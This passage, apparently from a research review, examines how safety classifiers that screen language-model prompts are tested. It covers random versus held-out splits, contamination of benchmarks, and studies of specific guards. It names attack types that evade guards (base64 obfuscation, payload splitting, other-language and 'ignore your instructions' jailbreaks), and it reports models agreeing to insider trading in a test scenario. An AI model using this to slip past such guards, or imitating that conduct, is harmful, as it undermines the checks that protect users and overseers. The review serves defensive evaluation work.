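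The result held for all three ways of choosing each method's settings, although the scores changed. When the researchers chose the settings using data from the hidden domain, the score for ordinary training rose to 68.9%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, because the hidden domain is no longer unseen. A guard developer who sets the alarm threshold on the held-out attacks makes the same mistake. Scores also varied greatly depending on which domain was hidden. On one dataset, classifiers trained the ordinary way got 98% of photographs right but only 78% of cartoons, so a test that hides only one domain can make a classifier look much better or worse than it usually is.

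*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose domains differ in ways that arise in practice, and fixes the held-out domains in advance instead of rotating them. A classifier that detects tumours in tissue images scored 93.2% on images from the hospitals it was trained on and 70.3% on images from a new hospital. On the new hospital's images, three special training methods did no better than ordinary training.

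Such a gap can also arise because the new domain is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, whose heads are harder to count where farmers plant more densely. To control for this, they replace some of the training data with examples from the new domain and test on that domain again. For wheat, this raised the score from 49.6% to 63.3%, so much of the poor performance came from unfamiliarity. The tumour figures lack this control. Guard developers could apply it by adding some prompts from a held-out attack to the training data and testing on the rest of that attack's prompts.

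*WILDS* selected datasets where new domains lower scores, so it is not evidence that they always do. It also lists several datasets where it found no appreciable drop, including one of Yelp reviews from different users. This gives some support to defenders of random splits, since carefully holding out a group may make no difference.

### Later results on unseen domains

Ordinary training remains hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies that found this, including one from 2025 in which a better-tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all recent special methods on Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to data that combine video, sound, text or vibration. They trained 7,402 networks and describe the gains from special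 methods as marginal.

That description fits their sentiment data better than their other data. The best method gained one point on sentiment, while special methods gained about five points on kitchen videos and eight on motor faults, where the best one scored 78.2% against 69.9% for ordinary training. But the method that did best on one kind of data could do badly on another, so nobody could have known in advance which to use. In the motor data, each domain is a different operating condition. A network trained on data from the held-out condition scored 99.9%, which suggests that examples from the new domain may help more than a special training method.

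A newer difficulty is that large pretrained models may already have seen the "unseen" domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) pointed out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured the effect on CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. People had taken CLIP's ability to recognise objects in sketches and paintings as a sign that it generalises beyond photographs, but at least 16 million of the 200 million images in a deduplicated version of its training data were sketches, paintings or similar. When the researchers trained CLIP on photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on such images.

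Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain that this left millions of other drawings in place. The same could happen with guards, which developers build from language models pretrained on huge amounts of text. Even if developers remove every paraphrase of a test prompt, the pretraining data may still include many discussions of its attack technique. Holding out the technique then removes it only from the fine-tuning data, and the guard may do worse on a technique that nobody had written about when pretraining ended.

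### From patients to prompts

Grouping by scenario requires someone to decide what counts as a scenario, a problem medical researchers don't have when they group by patient. The 850 requests that share one jailbreak template, for instance, could count as 850 scenarios or as one. Shulman handled a smaller version of this problem by reporting results at several levels of grouping. Grouping DroneRF segments by file lowered macro-F1 from 0.739 to 0.527, and also merging files from the same flight lowered it only slightly further, to 0.524. Guard developers could likewise report results grouped by wording, by request and by attack technique, which would show them which choices of unit change the results.

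The labels needed for grouping are often missing. The organisers of one hate-speech dataset declined to tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author, citing privacy and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023) describes a way to form groups without such labels. Züfle and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to detect hate speech, grouped the examples by similarity in the model's internal representations, and held out the groups farthest from the rest. On Reddit comments, F1 for hateful comments was about 82% under random splits and mostly between 0 and 25% under these splits. They regard this as an approximation of the worst case, and it would poorly predict performance in ordinary use. They found no simple property of the text that explained the difficulty,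 so these groups may not match anything a person would call a scenario.

The other difference is that attackers adapt to the classifier and patients don't. The average over held-out domains is a good forecast if the next domain comes from the same larger population as the known ones. That is plausible for a new hospital, but attackers choose what they send, so a guard's recall in use may be far below its average on the held-out techniques.

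## What held-out datasets and attack types show about safety classifiers

Studies of safety classifiers seldom hold out scenarios alone. Most hold out a whole dataset or type of attack. This removes the scenarios it contains from training, but usually removes a format, writing style or subject too. The drop in performance compared with a random split can therefore be larger than new scenarios alone would cause.

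### Seventeen datasets, each left out in turn

The largest comparison, by Fomin of the security firm Zenity, used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and ordinary text such as emails. The classifier was an activation probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. For each prompt, Fomin recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then turned a weighted sum of those activations into a probability that the prompt was malicious.

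The probe's AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation with random folds. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the AUC on those was just as high, at 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the AUC was 0.912. (Two datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out.) These AUCs mean that the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% of pairs when the dataset was held out.

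A smaller training set can't explain the drop. Cross-validation withholds 20% of the prompts at a time, while holding out even the largest dataset, with 15,000 prompts, withholds only 14%. The lower-scoring probes therefore trained on more prompts than the higher-scoring ones, though on fewer kinds.

Part of the drop may come from the way the AUC combines scores from 17 probes. Fomin ranked all the held-out prompts together, although a different probe had scored each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, its harmless prompts can outrank the other's malicious ones, even when both probes rank their own prompts correctly. This matters less in cross-validation, where the five probes train on almost the same mix of data.

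Accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem. The table covers the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on the official test set | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
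| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset. For Mosscap, the first covers 27,728 prompts from the official test set, and the second covers 10,114 from the pool that Fomin assembled, which limits most datasets to about 10,000 prompts each. Different samples are unlikely to explain the gaps of 16 to 25 points, but they could explain the two small ones. The official Deepset test has only 116 prompts, so accuracy on it has a standard error of almost four points.

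The larger gaps look worse as error rates. Mosscap consists of attempts to get a secret password out of a chatbot, and the share the probe missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Enron consists of ordinary emails, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A fixed threshold probably caused some of these errors. Fomin counted a prompt as malicious whenever its probability exceeded 0.5, but found that the best threshold varied widely across held-out datasets. An operator with some labelled prompts from the new source could recover part of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

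Across the 17 datasets, held-out accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Accuracy on AdvBench was 90.8%, even though AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, which alone could produce a gap. Every Enron email is harmless, so a probe that recognises Enron emails gets them all right in cross-validation without having learned anything about harm. Fomin therefore repeated the comparison on five datasets with a real mixture of labels. The gap in accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was still 12.5 points and ranged from 3.4 to 22.2. Weighting the four mixed datasets in the six-dataset table by size gives a similar gap of about 15 points.

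The 12.5-point gap is a rough figure, however. Adding a sixth dataset, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises it to 41.1 points, a gap too large to have come from the probe in the main results. That probe averaged 74% on the six datasets when Fomin left out each in turn, so its gap could be at most 26 points. This analysis may have used a different layer, or probes trained only on the mixed datasets. Training only on mixed datasets would make the 12.5 a stronger answer to the objection, because single-class datasets left in training could still have taught the probe to recognise sources instead of attacks, which would hurt it on a mixed dataset too.

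Besides Llama, three other language models also showed the gap, at between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUC. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which if anything makes these gaps look smaller. But Fomin points out that holding out whole datasets is too easy a test when the datasets were built the same way, and that it can err in either direction when they don't resemble real traffic. The 1.2-point gap on SafeGuard may only mean that other datasets in the collection closely resemble it.

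### One dataset, three attack types withheld

Akhi used a single dataset, so the source stays the same and mainly the type of attack changes. The 5,441 synthetic prompts fall into 16 categories, and their design removes two obvious shortcuts. Harmful and harmless instructions both appear inside the document a prompt quotes and after it, so a rule based on position classifies only 54.4% of these prompts correctly. Harmless prompts also contain typical attack words such as "ignore" and "override".

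Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small pretrained language model, three times with different random seeds. On a random 10% of the training pool, it scored 100% every time. Familiar openings may have helped, as 70.1% of these rows shared theirs with a training row. The second test set included three types of attack that were absent from training:

- obfuscation, such as instructions in base64 code or reversed text
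- payload splitting, which cuts an instruction into two parts for the model to reassemble
- attacks in other languages

On this test set the classifier averaged 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds, against 66.0% for always answering "malicious".

The two test sets also differ in their share of malicious prompts, which is about 48% in the training pool and 66% in the second test set. This affects accuracy because the classifier is much better at passing harmless prompts than at catching attacks. With the first set's share, its recall of 65.7% and false-positive rate of 5.7% would give an accuracy of about 81%. So the difference in shares accounts for roughly five of the 25 points.

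The choice of withheld attacks matters even more. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier's accuracy averaged 75.3%. It caught 88.1% of the 180 payload-splitting prompts but only 18.2% of the 300 obfuscated ones. Obfuscated prompts made up about nine in ten of the attacks it missed, and without them its accuracy would have been about 94%.

The same test set contains 323 attacks of familiar types. These come close to a held-out scenario test because neither their documents nor their attack instructions appeared in training. The classifier caught all of them, but new wording did cause errors on harmless prompts. The classifier flagged 21.5% of the 161 prompts that had a harmless instruction inside the document, after making no mistakes in the random test.

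ProtectAI v2, a published detector built on the same base model, scored 93.6% without any training on Akhi's dataset and caught all 300 obfuscated prompts, so those attacks are not inherently hard to flag. However, the detector may simply flag encoded text whether or not it is harmful, since it also flagged 44 of 50 harmless prompts with encoded text in a separate set.

Akhi's classifier did even worse on prompts from another source, catching only 22% of 60 hand-written injections in the public Deepset test set. A detector from the company deepset, trained on other prompts from that dataset, caught 98%. But it also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts in Akhi's second test set. Each detector did well on prompts from its own source and badly on the other's, much as Fomin's results would suggest.

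### Nine jailbreak sources, mixed or kept apart

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared eight classifiers on 43,523 deduplicated prompts from nine public sources of jailbreaks and harmful requests. They ran two tests. The first, D1, pooled all nine sources and split the prompts at random. They checked that no identical text appeared in both the training and test sets, but this check doesn't catch rewordings. The second, D2, used four sources for training and the other five, which include AdvBench and HarmBench, for testing.

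Five of the classifiers count words or short strings of characters and give more weight to those that are rare across the dataset. Three are support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a linear boundary between the two classes. The fourth is a random forest, and the fifth is LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other three classifiers are neural networks: DeBERTa-v3, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Mamba-130M, a small model with a different architecture from the other two. The table's last column is calculated from the reported scores and is approximate for DeBERTa and Gemma.

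| Classifier | F1 on D1 | F1 on D2 | Recall on D1 | Recall on D2 | Harmless D2 prompts flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 95.5% | 27.0% | 7 |
| SVM, characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 95.0% | 24.1% | 1 |
| SVM, both | 0.964 | 0.379 | 95.8% | 23.4% | 3 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 95.9% | 26.0% | 3 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 94.1% | 6.0% | 0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 95.5% | 47.9% | 19 |
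| Gemma-2-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 97.1% | 66.5% | 21 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 95.6% | 97.5% | 42 |

F1 is a poor measure for D2, because 3,196 of its 3,296 test prompts are malicious. A rule that flags everything scores 0.985, higher than any classifier in the table. PromptGuard-86M, a published guard that Majhi and colleagues tested without further training, scored 0.984 while flagging all 100 harmless prompts. Recall doesn't depend on the share of malicious prompts, so it gives a fairer comparison with D1, where 55% of the prompts are malicious. From D1 to D2, recall fell by about 30 points for Gemma and by 68 or more for the classifiers that count words or characters. The false-positive rates on D2 are much less certain because they rest on 100 prompts, all from one source.

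The D2 score of Mamba-130M, the apparent exception, is probably not a held-out result. Majhi and colleagues trained one version of this model on jailbreaks and deliberately garbled copies of them, then used it for all their tests. They made the garbled set from D1, which mixes all nine sources, so the model had very likely been trained on prompts from the five sources in the D2 test. Even so, it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in D2, compared with about 4% of those in D1.

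A more useful comparison keeps the D2 test set and changes only the training data. Gemma's F1 was 0.795 after training on the four sources and 0.997 after training on D1, which draws on all nine. DeBERTa's rose from 0.645 to 0.969. LightGBM's F1 on D2 is 0.412 in the main results and 0.991 in an appendix, presumably for a version trained on D1. The D2 prompts are clearly not too hard for these models. But training on D1 provides more than familiarity with the sources, because its training set is a random 70% of the prompts and so probably contains about 70% of the D2 test prompts. A cleaner control would train on some prompts from the five held-out sources and test on the rest, as Koh and colleagues did with images of wheat.

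D2 may also change what counts as an attack. The four training sources are collections of jailbreaks, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench consist largely of plain harmful requests. A classifier that has learned to detect role-play and "ignore your instructions" has few cues to use in a plain request for bomb-making instructions. This would hurt word-count classifiers most, since they have learned no weight for words that never appeared in training.

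Another experiment in the study fits this explanation. Majhi and colleagues trained a simple logistic regression on increasing numbers of words and word pairs. In D1, its F1 rose steadily from 0.896 with 100 of these features to 0.962 with 20,000. In D2, it peaked at 0.392 with 500 features and fell to 0.303 with 20,000. The additional vocabulary improved performance on more prompts from the same sources but, if anything, reduced it on prompts from new sources.

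### Tests that hold out scenarios

In all three studies, the held-out prompts differ from the training prompts in scenario and also in source or attack type. A strict comparison would split the same prompts once at random and once by scenario, keep everything else fixed, and report both scores. Such comparisons are still rare for safety classifiers.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) contains 35,000 prompts, many of them paraphrases by a language model, and puts every paraphrase of an original prompt on the same side of the split. A detector trained on these data still scored above 0.98 in F1 on the test set. Shire and Kim don't report a random split for comparison, but F1 can't exceed 1, so a random split could have added at most 0.02. Together with the result on the 323 familiar attacks in Akhi's test, this suggests that a detector loses little recall on new scenarios when its training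 data cover the same sources and types of attack. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only two datasets, both partly or wholly synthetic.

The same detector wrongly flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. Shire and Kim picked these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the false-positive rate in ordinary use. They tried every threshold for each detector they trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while limiting false alarms to at most 10% of these prompts.

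One possible cause is how the dataset was built. A language model rewrote every harmless prompt taken from a public collection, while many of the attacks apparently kept their original wording. A detector could have learned the rewriter's style as a sign of harmlessness, and keeping paraphrases in the same split doesn't prevent that.

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of split comes from a different task, detecting errors in a language model's reasoning. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests activation probes for this task with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and with folds that keep all variants of a problem together. The two AUCs were within 0.003 of each other on all five models, and the grouped score was slightly higher on three. Probes trained on four types of error also flagged the fifth. Grouping can therefore make almost no difference, but this may not be true for guards,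 because the same problem can occur both with and without an error, whereas all wordings of a harmful request have the same label.

In another study, of dishonesty probes, random folds did leak data between the training and test sets. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) averaged a model's activations over each reply, and short or formulaic replies sometimes produced identical or nearly identical averages. Random folds put some of these copies in both sets, and keeping each group of matching averages in one fold prevented the leak. Developers of probes should therefore look for duplicates in the activations as well as in the text.

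Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested a commercial detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice with the same model and features, once with random folds and once with near-duplicates kept in the same fold. This is nearly the right experiment for measuring leakage between training and test data, but they give no figure for the difference between the two runs, and their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the random folds. The difference would probably underestimate the leakage anyway, because two prompts count as near-duplicates only if their sets of five-character sequences overlap by about 80%, and a thorough paraphrase would fall well short of that.

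Goehausen and Sousa also offer a check that can't detect leakage. They compared the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels, found chance-level agreement, and concluded that the detector wasn't exploiting leaked rows. But a detector that had memorised every test prompt would also score at chance against shuffled labels. An informative check would retrain the detector on shuffled labels and test whether it still predicted the labels of held-out prompts.

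Contamination needs a separate check because no split removes it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checks for it by comparing one released detector's published training data with the benchmark people had used to praise that detector. The study also tests released detectors on the tool outputs an agent would screen, and counts how many of the agent's tasks their false alarms would block.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests activation probes that pick out the calls in which an agent leaks information. It tests them on a scenario absent from training and, in a second evaluation, on a mix of scenarios. Even on the held-out scenario, a rule that rates early rounds as risky gets a good AUC without any information about what the agent is doing, because leaks tend to come in earlier rounds than other calls. The study therefore compares calls only within the same scenario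 and round, where that rule has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

*DriftNet* (2026) trains and tests a prompt-injection detector on 12,536 records of agents' actions. The records come with two splits, and in the stricter one no task template appears in both the training and test data. The study uses only the stricter split because a detector could otherwise do well by recognising the task instead of the attack. Training and testing the same detector on the other split would show how much recognising the task helps.

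## The case that no fixed split is enough

A split controls only the data the tester trains on. Akhi could keep three types of attack out of a classifier's fine-tuning data, but an outsider can't do the same for a guard that a company has already trained and released. The company may not disclose its training data, and it probably started from a language model whose pretraining text included the public benchmarks. On the third view, therefore, no scenario is held out for every model, because a prompt that is absent from one guard's training data can be present in another's.

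This causes the most trouble when people compare guards. Suppose guards A and B both get 99% right on scenarios covered by their training data, but on new scenarios A gets 75% and B gets 85%. If A's training data covered 80% of a benchmark's scenarios and B's covered 10%, A scores 94.2% and B scores 86.4%. B scores almost eight points lower even though it is ten points better on new scenarios. Nobody can correct for this without knowing what share of the benchmark's scenarios each guard's training data covered.

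### Held out for one detector, familiar to another

Akhi's held-out test may be a case of this. ProtectAI v2, which shares a base model with Akhi's classifier but not its training data, scored 93.6%, while Akhi's classifier scored 75.5%. ProtectAI v2's lead came entirely from the withheld attack types, since it caught only about 80% of the two types that Akhi had included in training. It flagged about 11 of the test's 418 harmless prompts, fewer than half as many as Akhi's classifier, so flagging more harmless prompts doesn't explain its lead.

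Akhi's explanation is that ProtectAI v2 trained on a broader range of attacks, which is plausible, but outsiders can't fully check it. When timesler, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked about the training data in *Details of training dataset(s)*, a ProtectAI representative replied that the data combined public datasets with the company's own prompts, and described the company's policy as a balance between transparency and confidentiality. The 93.6% is therefore a score on an unknown mixture of familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

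Alibaba gives more detail about the training data for its guard, Qwen3Guard, but not enough to show whether the data overlaps with public benchmarks. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the training set has more than 1.19 million samples. The developers collected seed prompts for each category of harm, had language models write more prompts like them, and translated the data into 15 more languages. The report doesn't give the source of the seeds. If some came from public benchmarks, the training set could contain many rewordings of the test prompts even if it contains none of those prompts word for word.

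Developers sometimes don't know that their training data contains the test. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish guard model whose training data included 899 of the 900 test rows of PL-Guard, a benchmark the guard's developers had considered ideal for an outside test. They found the overlap only when they compared the texts directly. The guard had scored an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard, a result they then discarded. On another Polish benchmark, with no exact overlap, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 36% of the harmless prompts. Not all of the difference comes from memorisation, because the second benchmark is machine-translated and its labels are noisy. When the developers compared their guard with other companies' guards, they could audit only their own training data.

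### Test sets in the pretraining data

Goehausen and Sousa think public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model. They give no measurement, but researchers have recently measured this for other kinds of benchmark.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have had little or no training beyond pretraining. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out another complete question with its reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

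The researchers also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last among the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These scores may be too low, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. But the strict matching rule misses items that a model has memorised only in reworded form, which could make the scores too high.

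None of the 20 is a safety benchmark, so these figures don't measure how much of AdvBench or HarmBench any base model has memorised. They do show that exposure can differ enormously between base models released around the same time. Two developers could fine-tune guards on the same data, hold out the same scenarios, and still run different tests because they chose different base models. Memorising the prompts without their labels could also help a guard. Every prompt in AdvBench is harmful, so a guard that recognises the source can infer the label, as with the Enron emails.

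### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

The most direct evidence on released guards comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The public prompts are a mix of harmful requests, jailbreaks collected online and ordinary conversations. Most of the new prompts present a request as academic research, corporate security testing or a customer's problem.

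Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the large gaps may reflect overfitting to public benchmarks or contamination, but accepts that the study can't prove either.

The two sets also differ in their share of harmful prompts, though the exact shares are uncertain because Young's dataset table gives a total of 510 harmless prompts while its rows add up to 610. The smaller total is probably right, because it reproduces the guards' overall accuracies. The extra 100 are probably harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that Young listed but did not use. If so, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 and 10. A guard that allowed every prompt would then score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new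 one, a gap of 32 points without any memorisation.

Using recall removes this problem. Young reports each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to work out recall on each set, apart from a small uncertainty about the results on the ten harmless new prompts. The table covers the nine guards for which Young lists both accuracies, and its recall ranges allow for every possible result on those ten prompts.

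| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
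| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of attacks and harmless prompts, since it catches about a fifth of the attacks in both sets. Qwen3Guard does catch a smaller share of attacks, with recall falling by at least 53 points regardless of how it did on the ten harmless prompts. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, since Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at about eight points.

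A smaller gap between a guard's scores on public prompts and on new attacks doesn't show that it is the better guard, since one that guessed at random would have no gap. Young nonetheless concludes that the size of the gap should be the main measure of a guard, and that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit real deployments better than Qwen3Guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged 34% of the harmless prompts. Its larger relative, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, caught about as many of the new attacks and flagged only 12% of the harmless prompts, but it has a bigger gap because it does better on the public prompts.

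### Were the new prompts harder?

Even after a correction for the mix, the new prompts may be harder, or some of them may not be harmful. Young's examples suggest both. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, and another demands a refund on an eight-month-old purchase despite the shop's policy. Neither is clearly something that a guard trained to detect dangerous content should flag. Young reports close agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, but they may all have applied a different policy from the one the guards had learned. The new prompts are also a different kind of attack from the public ones, so even a guard with no exposure to any public benchmark might do worse on them.

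One way to separate difficulty from exposure is to write new items that match the old ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes how Scale AI did this with GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems that imitates GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some leading models did about as well on GSM1K as on GSM8K, while some models in the Phi and Mistral families did noticeably worse. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems, which is some evidence of exposure.

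Another is to measure the gap between old and fresh items for a model that hasn't memorised the old ones. *CoEval* (2026) fine-tuned a small model until it had memorised 200 public science questions, then tested it and a clean model on those questions and on 100 fresh ones. The clean model scored 0.10 lower on the fresh questions than on the public ones, and the contaminated model scored 0.26 lower. So memorisation accounts for only about 0.16 of the contaminated model's gap, and someone who tested only that model would have attributed the whole gap to memorisation.

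A better-controlled version of Young's study would use new requests written in the plain style of JailbreakBench and new jailbreaks written in the style of the collected ones. It would also include a guard whose training data is fully disclosed. Without these controls, contamination could explain most of Qwen3Guard's 53 points or very little of them.

The same uncertainty applies to *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which found that guards and general-purpose models score much higher on ten sets of public safety data than on ISE, apparently the developers' own test set. Many models exceeded an F1 of 95% on several of the public sets. The developers take this as a sign that the public sets are nearly saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish between good classifiers, but the same pattern would appear if the models had seen the public data in training.

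### Rewordings in the training data

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of text from the benchmark. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that this search misses reworded questions. They had a language model reword test questions until a string search no longer matched them, then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The MMLU score was about the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Translating the questions into Chinese also evaded the search and raised scores.

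That exposure was extreme, since the MMLU models were trained on the reworded test 16 times. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied how often reworded test items occur naturally in training data and what effect a realistic amount has. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of test items. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches.

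They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, once with clean data and once with contaminated data. In the contaminated data, 500 of the examples were replaced by rewordings of questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Each question had four rewordings, which matches the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. By the end of training, the contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the half they had seen reworded, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. For Olmo 3, part of the difference on the other half arose because the clean model got worse during training.

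The gain on the other half is a problem for testers who split a benchmark by scenario and assume that the held-out part is clean. Rewordings of some items in the model's earlier training data can raise its score on the rest, even though each scenario is on only one side of the split. On MuSR, most of the gain did not carry over to a related benchmark, though Olmo 3 scored so close to chance there that the comparison is weak. Whether the same thing happens with safety labels is untested.

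Such overlap isn't always clearly contamination. Many MBPP exercises are standard tasks, such as flattening a nested list, that programmers often write code for without copying a benchmark. Likewise, any reasonable training set for a guard will include requests for bomb-making instructions. If users send the same requests, the overlap is useful coverage, and the only mistake is to report the score as performance on new scenarios.

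### A published prompt that makes models look worse

Exposure to a published test may also lower a model's score. In 2024, researchers published a scenario that tests whether a model under pressure will trade on inside information. Another team later wrote 200 rewordings of the prompt, in four groups by length, and ran each 100 times on a range of chat models. Llama 3 went along with the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in only about 1% with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. Testing Llama 3 with the published prompt alone would have made it seem far more willing to break the law than its answers to the shorter versions suggest.

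The team suspects that publishing the scenario created this weakness, but the evidence is thin. Rewordings about as long as the original also produced high rates in Llama 3 and Qwen 3, so length may explain much of the difference. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the scenario was in the training data, and it included a marker string to help developers filter it out. The experiment also tested chat models deciding what to do rather than guards applying a label. It is better evidence that a single wording is a poor test than that exposure makes models misbehave.

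### New tests and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a private test set. Its main drawback is that other people can't check it or use it for comparison. Baszta's developers wanted to compare their guard with results from an earlier paper, but that paper used 3,000 private prompts from live traffic and did not report recall, so they had to rerun the other guards on public data. Readers also can't judge the labels. Young withheld most of the new prompts to prevent misuse, and readers can tell that some labels are debatable only because a few of the prompts appeared as examples.

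Private prompts also don't necessarily stay private, because testing a guard that runs on a company's servers means sending the prompts to that company. A related problem has appeared with coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that on 9 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro generated text containing rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. These counts are approximate because an automatic judge made them, but they suggest that hiding a test from a model during the task doesn't keep it out of the training data.

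A second remedy is to write new families of prompts, with several wordings for each new scenario. Rewording old scenarios takes less work but is less effective. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which studied memorisation of MMLU, concludes that paraphrasing counters word-for-word recall, but that detecting other kinds of memorisation requires new material.

New material is expensive, and whoever writes it influences the result. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Language models can write prompts more cheaply, but they may draw on attacks that are already public. Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) used a model to write the 50 prompts in *GuardNet*'s private test, and they acknowledge that it has this problem. Fifty prompts are also far too few, because measuring a recall of about 80% to within three percentage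 points either way takes nearly 700 independent harmful prompts, and several wordings of one scenario don't count as independent.

The third remedy is to test by date, using only prompts written after the guard's training data ended. Yang and colleagues called for one-time exams, similar to programming contests, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep adding new items. For detectors of prompt injection, Goehausen and Sousa propose testing on attacks created after the base model's cutoff date, but they have not yet done so. The relevant cutoff is the base model's or the guard's own, whichever is later, and companies don't always publish either date. Recent prompts may still reuse old ideas, since people keep posting old jailbreaks in new words.

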